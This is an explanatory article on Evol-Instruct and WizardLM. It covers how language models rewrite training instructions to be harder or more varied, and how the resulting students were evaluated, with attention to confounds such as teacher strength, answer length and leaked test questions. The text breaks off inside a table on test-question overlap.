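# Evol-Instruct and its successors: rewriting training instructions to make them harder and more varied

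## What is instruction evolution, and what was it meant to fix?

Instruction evolution uses a language model to rewrite simple instructions into large numbers of harder or different ones, which are then used to train another model. For example, "1+1=?" can become "In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2?", which requires some knowledge of number systems rather than just addition. The initial set of simple instructions is called the seed data. The language model rewrites every instruction in the pool once per round, usually for several rounds. A language model then answers the rewritten instructions, and the instructions and answers together become training data.

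The method became known in 2023 through Evol-Instruct, a set of rewriting prompts, and WizardLM, the models that researchers at Microsoft and Peking University trained on the results. The example above is theirs. *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows a small tree of rewrites that starts at "1+1=?" and reaches a cubic equation, a table of the speed of light in air, water and glass, and a question about chlorophyll. Machine rewriting is cheap, but it can produce faulty questions. One in the tree is "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?", which has no sensible answer because sound does not travel in a vacuum.

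Developers of training data still use instruction evolution. *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied WizardLM's strategies in building an open dataset of 1.5 million chat instructions. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) used a model to make programming requests more complex, which added 112 million pairs of requests and answers before filtering.

### Evolver, teacher and student

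Pretraining teaches a large language model to continue a passage of text. A pretrained model may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and responses so that it does what users ask.

The first instruction-tuning datasets drew on existing collections of language-processing tasks, such as translation or summarisation, with a few hand-written instructions for each. Xu and colleagues criticise these datasets because all the examples in a collection share the same few instructions, and because an instruction usually asks for one thing, whereas people often want several at once. OpenAI got better results with open-ended instructions from real users and hired annotators, but it did not release the data, and other groups could not easily afford to collect their own.

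Instruction evolution uses language models to do most of that human work. An evolver model rewrites the instructions, a teacher model writes the responses, and developers then train a student model on the evolved instructions and responses. One model often fills two of these roles. In the WizardLM work, ChatGPT was both evolver and teacher, and the student was LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights researchers could obtain and train.

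A student model learns from the teacher's responses as well as from the instructions, so it also picks up habits unrelated to how hard the instructions are. Alpaca, an early student model from Stanford, typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT because its teacher did. If a student improves after training on evolved data, the improvement may come from the harder instructions or just from a good teacher.

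### The data available in early 2023

The dataset used to train that model is also called Alpaca, and it supplied WizardLM's seed data. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write more instructions and answers. This process, a simplified form of the earlier Self-Instruct method, produced 52,000 distinct instructions for less than $500. Training the smallest LLaMA model on them took three hours on eight graphics processors. In a blind comparison judged only by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The test was small, but it persuaded many people that an academic group could make a usable assistant from machine-written data.

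Vicuna, which followed later the same month, used requests written by people and replies written by ChatGPT. According to the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a team of university researchers collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and trained LLaMA on them. The team did not release the conversations as a dataset.

Neither source let its users control how hard the instructions were. Self-Instruct produces more instructions like the examples in the prompt, and ShareGPT contains whatever people happened to ask. Xu and colleagues thought that human-written instructions in particular were mostly easy or moderately difficult, and they attributed the shortage of hard ones to annotators tiring and being unable to sustain the effort. The preprint of their paper, *WizardLM* (2023), suggests two more reasons, that few annotators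 are experts and that composing a complex instruction takes a lot of mental effort. Since human annotation is also slow and expensive, the researchers wanted an automatic method that could produce difficult instructions at low cost.

The explanation does not quite fit their evidence. Their figures on difficulty come from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users posted conversations they had started for their own purposes. These users were not hired annotators, so annotator fatigue and a lack of expert annotators cannot explain why their requests were easy. It seems more likely that much of what people want from a chatbot is easy. There is still a case for rewriting, since a model that has seen few hard requests may well fail when it gets one. But a dataset with many more hard instructions differs from ordinary use, and only experiments can show whether that difference helps.

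Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT score each instruction from 1 to 10, without giving reasons. They later compared its scores with ratings from GPT-4 and from people and reported good agreement. But the rating prompt combines "difficulty and complexity" into one score, and an instruction can be high in one but low in the other.

### Complexity, difficulty, diversity and coverage

The complexity of an instruction is how many requirements, concepts or steps it contains. "Name five fruits" is very simple. "Name five fruits in alphabetical order, in capitals, separated by commas" is more complex because it adds three requirements.

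Difficulty is how likely a given model is to answer an instruction badly. "Multiply 48,271 by 90,613" has only one requirement, but a small model from 2023 without a calculator would almost always get it wrong, while it would have much less trouble with the list of fruits. A reader can count an instruction's requirements from the text, but has to try the instruction on a model to find out how difficult it is. The result also depends on the model, since the same multiplication is trivial for a system that can run code.

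Diversity is how much the instructions in a dataset differ from one another. A thousand multiplication problems with different numbers have hardly any diversity, however difficult each one is.

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the topics and skills users need. A thousand requests for poems on different subjects and in different forms are fairly diverse, but they include nothing about spreadsheet formulas. Real datasets have similar gaps. Xu and colleagues sampled 2,000 instructions each from Alpaca and ShareGPT and had ChatGPT identify the mathematical ones, which made up 11.8 per cent of the Alpaca sample and 4.3 per cent of the ShareGPT sample. A student model would therefore get much less mathematical training from ShareGPT than from Alpaca, however difficult the other instructions were.

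Rewriting tends to change several of these properties at once. An added constraint raises complexity by definition, but whether it raises difficulty depends on the constraint and the model. If the constraint brings in a new subject, such as a legal rule or a file format, it also increases diversity and perhaps coverage. Evol-Instruct mixes these aims deliberately. Some of its prompts make an instruction harder, and one produces a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. Researchers therefore can't tell from the student's improvement alone which change caused it.

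### How researchers test the students

Six tests recur in the results. MT-Bench, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) introduced to a wider public, uses GPT-4 to grade a model's replies in multi-turn conversations. AlpacaEval uses single open-ended instructions and measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH contains harder problems from school competitions. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, each requiring a short Python function. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.

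MT-Bench and AlpacaEval depend on a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. A program can check answers to the other four by comparing the final result in GSM8K and MATH, running the code in HumanEval, and applying a rule for each constraint in IFEval. Model judges make it possible to test open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, but their verdicts should be interpreted with some care. When LMSYS had GPT-4 compare Vicuna with other chatbots on 80 questions, it described the exercise as "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, two subjects in which evolved instructions are supposed to help.

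Most of the six tests are now too easy for the strong models of 2026. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how many capable models have reported scores on them. It draws on the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Of the four tests with checkable answers, MATH ranked highest at 64th, followed by IFEval at 104th, HumanEval at 113th and GSM8K at 140th. Only four of the models had a reported HumanEval score, and only ten had one for GSM8K. The average GSM8K score of those ten, weighted towards stronger models, was about 92 per cent.

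*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its best models score close to the highest observed result and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. It measures this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected from a test of that size. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, and the paper names HumanEval as a test that saturated quickly.

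Developers have partly stopped reporting such scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without a reported result on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The same paper warns that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may also omit a test for cost or marketing reasons.

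MT-Bench scores for older and weaker models are similarly close together. Li and colleagues compared their own student models with the official versions of the same open models and two OpenAI models from 2023, and every MT-Bench score fell between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10. AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of AlpacaEval, still separated the same models, with scores from 17.1 to 46.1 per cent.

This has little effect on the early experiments on instruction evolution, because their student models scored far below the ceiling. Xu and colleagues retrained a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca with answers from ChatGPT and measured it at 8.35 per cent on GSM8K and 9.2 per cent on HumanEval. Vicuna, at the same size, reached 24.34 and 12.5 per cent. The tests could therefore show a real difference between two small student models of 2023. A gain in that range is weak evidence about a model that already solves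 nearly all of GSM8K, because most of the evolved instructions of 2023 would no longer be difficult for it.

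## How does Evol-Instruct rewrite an instruction?

Evol-Instruct sends each instruction to a language model with one of six fixed prompts, chosen at random. Five of the prompts are for making the instruction harder, which Xu and colleagues call in-depth evolving. The sixth is for writing a new and rarer instruction in the same domain, which they call in-breadth evolving.

### One round, step by step

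Evol-Instruct starts from a seed dataset, D(0). For WizardLM, this was Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and responses. A language model had written these, so WizardLM's training instructions involved almost no human annotation.

In the first round, a program randomly picks one of the six prompts, with equal probability, for each instruction in the pool. The evolver, ChatGPT, uses that prompt to rewrite the instruction. ChatGPT then receives the new instruction alone, as an ordinary request, and answers it. Finally, a filter checks the rewrite and the answer for signs of failure, such as a rewrite that adds nothing to the original or one that ChatGPT could not answer.

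If the rewrite passes, it replaces its parent in the pool, and the new instruction and answer join the dataset D(1). If it fails, the parent returns to the pool unchanged and gets another random draw of a prompt in the next round. A second draw can help because some prompts suit an instruction better than others. For example, it is hard to add reasoning steps to "Name five fruits" but easy to add a constraint.

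WizardLM's data went through four such rounds, which produced D(1) to D(4). Xu and colleagues' 2023 preprint already describes how they then merged all four with the seed data and shuffled everything, so that the student would see easy and hard instructions throughout training. The merged data therefore contain "1+1=?" as well as the harder instructions evolved from it.

The merged set had about 250,000 instructions. The main WizardLM model was trained on a random 70,000 of them, to match the size of Vicuna's dataset. Seed instructions made up about a fifth of the merged set, so roughly 14,500 of the 70,000 were probably Alpaca instructions that ChatGPT had never rewritten.

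Anyone who reuses the method has to decide whether to keep the instructions from earlier rounds. Argilla's *EvolInstruct*, a component in an open-source library for synthetic data, picks a rewriting prompt at random and lets users set the number of rounds. By default, it returns only the last rewrite of each instruction, without an answer. The resulting dataset has none of the easier instructions that Xu and colleagues deliberately included.

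### The five in-depth prompts

Four of the in-depth prompts are identical except for one sentence. In the shared text, Xu and colleagues tell ChatGPT to act as a "Prompt Rewriter" and to produce a more complex version that is "a bit harder to handle" for AI systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new version must still be reasonable, and people must be able to understand and answer it. The researchers wanted challenging instructions, but not ones the model had arbitrarily imagined.

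The words "a bit" and a limit on length are meant to keep each step small. A rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, so four rounds under these prompts should lengthen an instruction by at most 80 words. Xu and colleagues thought that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student generalise worse, though they did not test this by removing the limit. Small steps are also useful because ChatGPT has to answer the rewritten instructions. If a rewrite goes far beyond what ChatGPT can do, the student learns from a bad answer.

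A word limit controls length better than it controls difficulty. Adding four words to "Name a prime number" gives "Name a prime number with exactly 300 digits", which is far harder. Difficulty also rose unevenly in WizardLM's data. When ChatGPT rated the instructions from 1 to 10, the Alpaca seeds averaged 3.00 and the four rounds averaged 5.48, 6.35, 6.84 and 7.08. The increase shrank from about two and a half points in the first round to about a quarter of a point in the fourth.

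Another clause requires the evolver to keep any tables, code or other input, because a request such as "Find the error in this code" is useless without the code. A further clause forbids copying labels such as "given prompt" and "rewritten prompt" from the template, since they would make no sense in a standalone instruction.

The sentence that differs between the four prompts gives the method of rewriting. Suppose the instruction is "Suggest a way to reduce food waste."

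- **Add constraints.** The evolver adds one more requirement, for example "Suggest a way to reduce food waste that costs a school canteen nothing."
- **Deepen.** If the instruction inquires about an issue, the evolver can increase the depth and breadth of the inquiry. It might add "and explain why households waste food in the first place".
- **Make concrete.** The evolver replaces general concepts with more specific ones, as in "Suggest a way for a small bakery to throw away less bread."
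- **Add reasoning steps.** If a few simple thoughts are enough to solve the task, the evolver can rewrite it to request reasoning in several steps. The result might be "Compare two ways to reduce food waste step by step and work out which saves more."

Some of these methods don't reliably make an instruction harder. A specific question can be easier than a general one, and many people would find it easier to advise the bakery than to say something useful about food waste in general. The reasoning prompt has a similar weakness, because a rewrite can add a request for several steps to a problem that doesn't need them. For example, adding "Explain your reasoning step by step" to "What is 1+1?" would satisfy the prompt without making the sum harder.

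The fifth in-depth prompt complicates the input by adding material that the student has to read, such as code, a table or a formula. Xu and colleagues found that the other prompts worked without examples, but they gave this one five, which add XML data, a database table, Python code, a web page and a shell command. They left a sixth item, with JSON data, for ChatGPT to complete. The longer versions in the examples read like posts on a programming forum. In one, "Shell scp file" becomes a question from someone who wants to copy a file from a remote server, can reach only port 80, and has pasted in the failed command and its error message.

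This prompt has much looser limits than the others. Its full version has no word limit, and its wording is "more difficult" instead of "a bit harder". In the XML example, a ten-word instruction becomes a long post with a data file and a PHP script. About one rewrite in six comes from this prompt, and so lacks the restraint that Xu and colleagues thought necessary, although a long input does not always make a task hard.

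### The in-breadth prompt

With the in-breadth prompt, ChatGPT acts as a "Prompt Creator" and uses the given instruction as inspiration for a completely new one. The new instruction should be in the same domain but "even more rare", and similar in length and difficulty. The request about food waste might become "Suggest a way to store seed potatoes through a mild winter."

Xu and colleagues added the in-breadth prompt because datasets such as Alpaca and ShareGPT are small and lack variety in topics and skills. In-depth rewriting alone would mostly produce harder versions of tasks already in the seed data. The in-breadth prompt asks for rarity to bring in less common tasks, which a model might seldom produce if asked only for something new.

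Each prompt gives the evolver one instruction and no information about the rest of the dataset, so it can't check which topics are rare. Thousands of calls may well return the same few unusual subjects, and nothing in the prompt directs the evolver towards topics that the dataset lacks.

### From "1+1=?" to photosynthesis

Xu and colleagues' tree of examples, which starts from "1+1=?", shows that some steps add much more difficulty than others. One branch makes the sum concrete by asking how many fruits a person with an apple has after receiving a banana. This is longer, but hardly more difficult for a model that can add one and one. Another branch adds reasoning and leads to the equation x^3 + 2x + 3 = 7. Its only real solution is about 1.18, and finding it takes algebra or numerical approximation, which makes the problem much more than "a bit harder".

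A third branch complicates the input. The sum becomes "1/(sqrt(2) + 4^2) = ?", which a pocket calculator can solve. A later version puts a similar formula in Python code and replaces the fixed numbers with a random integer between 1 and 10. This question looks more technical, but it has no single right answer because the result depends on which integer the program draws.

Elsewhere in the tree, the evolver produces a question about how to prove that 1+1=2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture". The rewrite adds a famous name from mathematics, but the question doesn't make sense. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which doesn't help prove that 1+1=2.

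In-breadth evolving produces a question outside arithmetic, "What is the speed of light in a vacuum?" In-depth evolving then rewrites that question. Deepening turns it into a question about how physicists measure and define the speed of light, and complicating the input produces a table of materials to fill in. A later question is about the role of chlorophyll and includes the chemical equation for photosynthesis. The in-breadth prompt requires the evolver to stay in the same domain, but this one seed has led to arithmetic, physics and plant biology. That is good for diversity, but the chlorophyll question is not a harder version of "1+1=?" in any useful sense.

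### What the procedure costs

Xu and colleagues calculate that evolving 52,000 instructions over four rounds, with three calls per instruction in each round, takes 52,000 × 4 × 3 = 624,000 calls to ChatGPT. One call rewrites the instruction, one answers the rewrite, and one checks whether the new and old instructions are really different. Failed rewrites also use calls, because the filter relies partly on ChatGPT's answer and so the pipeline must generate one before it can discard the instruction.

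If every rewrite had succeeded, the final dataset would have contained 52,000 seeds and 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 instructions. The reported total of about 250,000 suggests that some 10,000 rewrites failed, or roughly 5 per cent, though this is only an estimate because the total is rounded. The process took a little over three calls for each new instruction in the dataset and required no human writing.

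### How often does the task change?

Evol-Instruct chooses a prompt at random in each round, so an instruction has a one-in-six chance of getting the in-breadth prompt. If every rewrite succeeds, the probability that an instruction still descends from its seed by in-depth rewriting alone after four rounds is (5/6)^4, or about 48 per cent.

| Round | In-depth rewriting only | At least one change of task |
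|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 4 | 48% | 52% |

About half of the fourth-round instructions therefore have a change of task in their history. If 5 per cent of rewrites fail, regardless of which prompt produced them, the share with no change of task rises only to about 50 per cent. Across the merged dataset, which includes the seeds and the earlier rounds, about 28 per cent of instructions have a change of task in their history.

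Xu and colleagues trained separate students on the seed data and on each round's data, about 52,000 instructions each time, and found that performance rose with the complexity of the instructions. But the share of instructions with a changed task also rose, from none in the seed data to about half in round four. A student trained on the last round gets both harder instructions and more tasks that were not in Alpaca, so the comparison cannot show which helped. Separating the two effects would take one run with only the five in-depth prompts and another with only the in-breadth prompt.

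The balance between difficulty and diversity also depends on how many prompts of each kind a developer includes. Argilla's *evol_instruct*, another version of the step, omits the prompt for complicating the input, which leaves four in-depth prompts and one that changes the task. If all five are equally likely to be chosen, this omission gives more weight to diversity, and an instruction has a 41 per cent chance, or (4/5)^4, of going through four rounds without a change of task.

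### In what sense is this evolution?

Xu and colleagues call Evol-Instruct an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms usually keep a population of candidate solutions, change them at random, score each one on how well it does its job, and let the best produce most of the next generation. Evol-Instruct has a population, the pool of instructions, and makes randomly chosen changes. Xu and colleagues call in-breadth evolving "mutation". The filter removes some failures.

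Evol-Instruct does not select instructions by how much they improve the student model. The student starts training only after all four rounds are over, so its results cannot influence which instructions survive. Every rewrite that passes the filter goes into the next round and is rewritten once there, regardless of its value for training. The difficulty ratings have no influence either, since Xu and colleagues used them only to analyse the finished data. Instructions get harder over the rounds because the prompts keep instructing the model to make them harder. To select by performance, a system would have to train students during the process, or at least predict which instructions would help them, and keep the best ones.

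### Turning the old answer into a near miss

Evol-Instruct treats an instruction and its rewrite as separate training examples. Katz-Samuels, Li and colleagues at Amazon showed in *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the connection between them can also be useful. Suppose the original instruction is "Give me 3 examples of sports" and the answer is "Hockey, basketball, football." The evolver adds a request to list the sports in alphabetical order. The old answer is now nearly right but in the wrong order, while the new answer, "Basketball, football, hockey", is fully correct. The researchers train the student on the evolved instruction with both answers, marking the new one as better.

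Ordinary instruction tuning uses only good answers and weights every word in them equally, although only the order matters here. A pair of similar answers makes the important difference much clearer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy of the model from before this stage.

Small steps matter even more in this method than in Evol-Instruct, because the old answer is a near miss only if the instruction has hardly changed. Katz-Samuels and colleagues kept the limit of 10 to 20 added words but replaced the original operations with 22 narrower ones, grouped under content, style, format, reasoning and breadth. One rewrite takes a question about why vitamins have letters for names and asks for the answer in a paragraph of three to five sentences. Claude 2, an Anthropic model,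 both rewrote the instructions and wrote the answers. Four rounds starting from ShareGPT instructions produced 104,499 pairs of answers.

The student was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been instruction-tuned. Before the new training, it met all the constraints in 45.1 per cent of IFEval's prompts, by the stricter of the test's two measures. Training on all the pairs raised this to 58.4 per cent. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used the same seed data and teacher to produce pairs in a more common way, by generating two answers to one instruction and having a model choose the better. A student trained on those pairs scored only 35.9 per cent.

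Another experiment suggests that much of the gain came from the contrast between better and worse answers. DPO on 30,000 of the pairs, mixed with a general preference dataset, brought the student to 52.9 per cent. Ordinary instruction tuning on only the better answers left it at 44.5 per cent, slightly below where it started. The general preference dataset does not explain the difference, since DPO on that dataset alone also gave 44.5 per cent. But this student had already trained on evolved instructions from an earlier project, so it may have had little left to learn from similar good answers. The improvement was also limited to following constraints. After training on the 104,499 pairs alone, the student's MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 6.74 to 6.61.

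The method works less well with in-breadth rewriting. If the evolver writes a completely new instruction, the old answer is about something else, and the student learns little from seeing that it is wrong. Katz-Samuels and colleagues accept some pairs like this because DPO changes the model very little when it already strongly prefers the better answer. A worse problem is that the old answer sometimes satisfies the new instruction. If the model had originally replied "Basketball, football, hockey", the list would already have been in alphabetical order, and the student would have been trained to avoid a correct answer. The procedure checks the quality of the new answer but does not check that the old one is wrong.

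## Did models trained on evolved instructions improve, and what else could explain it?

Models trained on evolved instructions did better than comparable models on most tests used in 2023, with the largest gains in code, mathematics and open-ended chat. Harder or more varied instructions may explain the gains, but a stronger teacher model, longer answers, or test questions hidden in the training data could also have raised scores. The evidence against these other explanations is uneven. Later experiments suggest that the gain shrinks as the base model gets stronger.

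### WizardLM against Alpaca and Vicuna

For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on 70,000 examples and compared it with Alpaca and Vicuna models of the same size. Alpaca's dataset was too small for an equal comparison, so they generated another 18,000 instructions with Self-Instruct, replaced the original answers with ChatGPT's, and retrained Alpaca. They used the published Vicuna model, which had been trained on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations.

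The WizardLM paper reports results on nine tests. Four measure knowledge and common sense: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and TruthfulQA (common falsehoods). Another four are HumanEval, GSM8K, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The last is WizardEval, a set of 218 real requests that the researchers collected from places such as GitHub and Reddit. GPT-4 scores the WizardEval answers on a scale where ChatGPT gets 100.

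| Test | Alpaca-13B | Vicuna-13B | WizardLM-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.63 | 50.84 | 52.92 | 70.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.62 | 52.68 | 50.55 | 47.0 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 8.35 | 24.34 | 37.15 | 80.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.25 | 70.43 | 75.31 | 89.37 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 4.78 | 6.21 | 6.35 | 7.94 |
| WizardEval | 76.6 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Average of all nine | 43.44 | 54.60 | 58.96 | 76.15 |

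The average multiplies MT-Bench scores by ten to put them on the same scale as the rest. WizardLM leads Alpaca by 15.5 points, and half of that lead comes from the three tests scored by a model. AlpacaEval alone accounts for 30 per cent of the lead. WizardLM leads Vicuna by only 4.4 points, and more than 60 per cent of that comes from HumanEval and GSM8K, where a program checks the answers. As a general chat assistant, WizardLM was barely better than Vicuna, scoring 0.14 points more on MT-Bench, and it did worse on TruthfulQA.

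Alpaca was also a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B, a stronger base model, and the Alpaca version scored 32.05 on GSM8K and 19.2 on HumanEval. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Mistral-7B without instruction tuning at 37.8 and 30.5. Training on Alpaca data seems to have made Mistral worse at both tasks, though the test conditions may have differed. That would explain part of WizardLM's lead over Alpaca, but not all of it, because the WizardLM version of Mistral scored 59.49 on GSM8K and 37.8 on HumanEval, well above the untuned model.

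### What people preferred

The 2023 preprint describes an earlier experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Xu and colleagues had ten annotators rank answers from WizardLM, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written them. WizardLM beat Vicuna more often than it lost, by 12.4 percentage points on the 218 requests that later became WizardEval and by 3.8 points on the 80 questions that Vicuna's developers had used.

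Against ChatGPT, WizardLM won 28.0 per cent of the comparisons and lost 40.8 per cent. But on the hardest requests, rated 8 or more out of 10, it won 42.9 per cent and lost 35.0 per cent. This is surprising for a small model whose training answers all came from ChatGPT, but it is based on few requests. Even if half of the 218 test requests had been that hard, the 7.9-point margin would amount to about nine requests.

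GPT-4's ratings of the same models differed from the annotators'. ChatGPT scored higher on the hard requests, with WizardLM reaching about 88 per cent of its score. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators' preference for tidy, vivid formatting and the extra credit they gave to working code and correct mathematics. Formatting has little to do with the ability to handle complex instructions, so this explanation weakens the human evaluation it is meant to defend.

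One example in the WizardLM paper is a request for a simple version control system in C++, rated 10 for difficulty. Alpaca replied "As an AI language model, I cannot write code" and listed ten steps, the last of which was to train the team. WizardLM wrote a long program, which is clearly closer to what the user wanted. However, the program appears to define one of its methods twice, an error that a compiler would reject but a reader judging by appearance would miss.

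### Other seeds, sizes and evolvers

Xu and colleagues also changed parts of the 13-billion-parameter experiment one at a time. Starting from ShareGPT requests instead of Alpaca's raised the average from 58.96 to 61.87 and MT-Bench from 6.35 to 6.76, but lowered GSM8K from 37.15 to 31.46. They attributed the drop to the smaller share of mathematics in ShareGPT.

Having more mathematics in the training data can only be part of the reason. The unevolved Alpaca data also had more mathematics than ShareGPT, yet the model trained on it scored far below Vicuna on GSM8K. What the questions require and how fully the teacher answers them seem to matter at least as much as how many of them are mathematical.

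The ShareGPT version also allows a fairer comparison with Vicuna because both start from the same kind of user request. With evolved instructions, AlpacaEval rose from 70.43 to 86.32, HumanEval from 12.5 to 25.0 and GSM8K from 24.34 to 31.46, while MMLU barely changed. This suggests that the rewritten data changed how the student used its knowledge without adding much new knowledge. Differences in training between the published Vicuna and the WizardLM models may still account for some of the gain.

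Training on the full 250,000 examples instead of 70,000 raised the average by only 1.3 points, to 60.30. Scores can vary that much during training. The average of a 65-billion-parameter WizardLM rose from 68.12 to 69.89 and then fell to 69.40 over the last half-pass through the data. More than tripling the evolved data therefore had little effect, if any.

In another version, the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat replaced ChatGPT as the evolver, and the average fell to 56.27, still above Vicuna. In Evol-Instruct, one model normally writes both the instructions and the answers, so Llama-2 probably wrote the answers too. In *Tag-Evol*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated the two roles by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer all the instructions and varying only the evolver. The student scored 68.3 on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter evolver and 66.1 with the 72-billion-parameter one. If a much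 smaller evolver does no harm, the lower scores with Llama-2 more likely came from its answers than from its rewrites.

Xu and colleagues' most direct evidence that complexity helps is the rise in average scores from one round's student model to the next. ChatGPT wrote the answers in all four rounds, and the number of examples stayed about the same, so neither a change of teacher nor more data can explain the rise between the first round and the fourth. But the answers very likely got longer as the share of changed tasks grew, and that could also have raised the scores.

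### A better teacher

Xu and colleagues compared WizardLM with Alpaca and Vicuna after replacing Alpaca's original training answers, which came from a weaker model, with answers from ChatGPT. All three models therefore learned from ChatGPT, so a stronger teacher cannot explain much of WizardLM's lead over the other two. However, Vicuna's training data came from ShareGPT, whose users may have talked to different versions of ChatGPT.

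Comparisons between published datasets often don't control for the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) scored answers in several collections of programming data by how many automatically generated tests the code passed, then looked at where the best 160,000 examples came from. An evolved dataset with answers from GPT-4 supplied almost as many as the top source, which consisted of real code changes. DolphCoder, evolved in the same way but with answers from GPT-3.5, supplied 11.16 per cent. Code Alpaca, a set of programming instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, supplied 2.04 per cent. The datasets differ in size, which affects these shares, but the ranking follows the strength of the teacher. Comparing Code Alpaca with an evolved dataset answered by GPT-4 therefore means comparing two teachers as well as two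 sets of instructions.

Even with a fixed teacher, the instruction affects how much the student can learn. ChatGPT can answer "1+1=?" with a single digit. Asked for the real solution of a cubic equation, it will probably write out several steps, and the student learns from each of them. This may be one of the main ways evolved instructions help. But harder instructions usually come with longer answers, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

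### Longer answers

Each model was trained on 70,000 examples, but examples can differ in length. A request with four requirements normally needs a longer reply than a request with one, so WizardLM probably trained on more text than Alpaca. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations, each of which can contain many replies. Zeng and colleagues assumed an average of five exchanges per conversation when they estimated costs. At that rate, Vicuna's 70,000 conversations would hold about 350,000 replies, five times as many as WizardLM's training data. More text is thus a plausible reason for WizardLM's lead over Alpaca, but not over Vicuna.

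Answer length can also affect a model judge's scores. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this on the version of AlpacaEval that uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference model. They prompted models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Changing only this instruction raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its standard answers from 22.9 per cent with the concise prompt to 64.3 per cent with the detailed one.

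Their correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference answer:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the general quality of the two models, and the instruction term represents how hard each request is. The length term is φ · tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length, estimated separately for each model. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in the length difference has a smaller effect. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long.

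The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models on their own requests, from 0.94 to 0.98. Some open models dropped several places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

WizardLM's AlpacaEval scores have no correction for length, and they come from an earlier version of the test, so readers can't simply subtract the judge's bias towards longer answers. The figures for the original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca give some idea of the bias's size. Length control more than doubled that model's win rate, from 2.6 to 5.9 per cent. Alpaca's short answers had lowered its score, but it would have lost most comparisons anyway.

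Evolved data show the effect of length more directly. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on only the 1,000 longest examples in Evol-Instruct-70k, the published WizardLM data, and compared it with a student trained on the whole set. Both GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model, preferred the student trained on 1,000 examples, which also wrote the longest answers of all the students tested.

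The judges may have rewarded length itself, or the longest examples may have taught the most because they were the most detailed. Either way, most of the 70,000 evolved instructions were unnecessary for a high score from a model judge, so a gain on AlpacaEval doesn't measure how much the added difficulty taught the student model.

WizardLM's lead over Vicuna was widest on GSM8K and HumanEval, which are scored without a judge, so a judge's taste can't explain it. Length may still help there, because a student model that has learned to write out its working makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. For code, Wang, He and colleagues compared ways of choosing 40,000 training examples from a large pool. They tested the students on LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. Students scored 11.5 per cent when the examples were chosen at random, 13.0 when the longest instructions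 were chosen, and 13.6 when the examples were chosen by a model trained to recognise later rounds of evolution. Choosing by length alone therefore gave most of the improvement over random choice that the trained model gave.

### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a test question in training may answer it correctly from memory. Instruction evolution could put test questions into the training set if the seed data already contains them or if the evolver reproduces them from its own training data.

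Zeng and colleagues checked for overlap between the training data and a test by counting sequences of eight or thirteen consecutive words that appear in both. *Tag-Evol* repeats this check with similar seed data.

| Check | Test | 8-word matches, seed data | 8-word matches, after Evol-Instruct | 13-word matches, seed data | 13-word matches, after Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GSM8K | 202 | 87 | 44 | 4 |
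| Zeng and colleagues | HumanEval | 22 | 80 | 0 | 4 |
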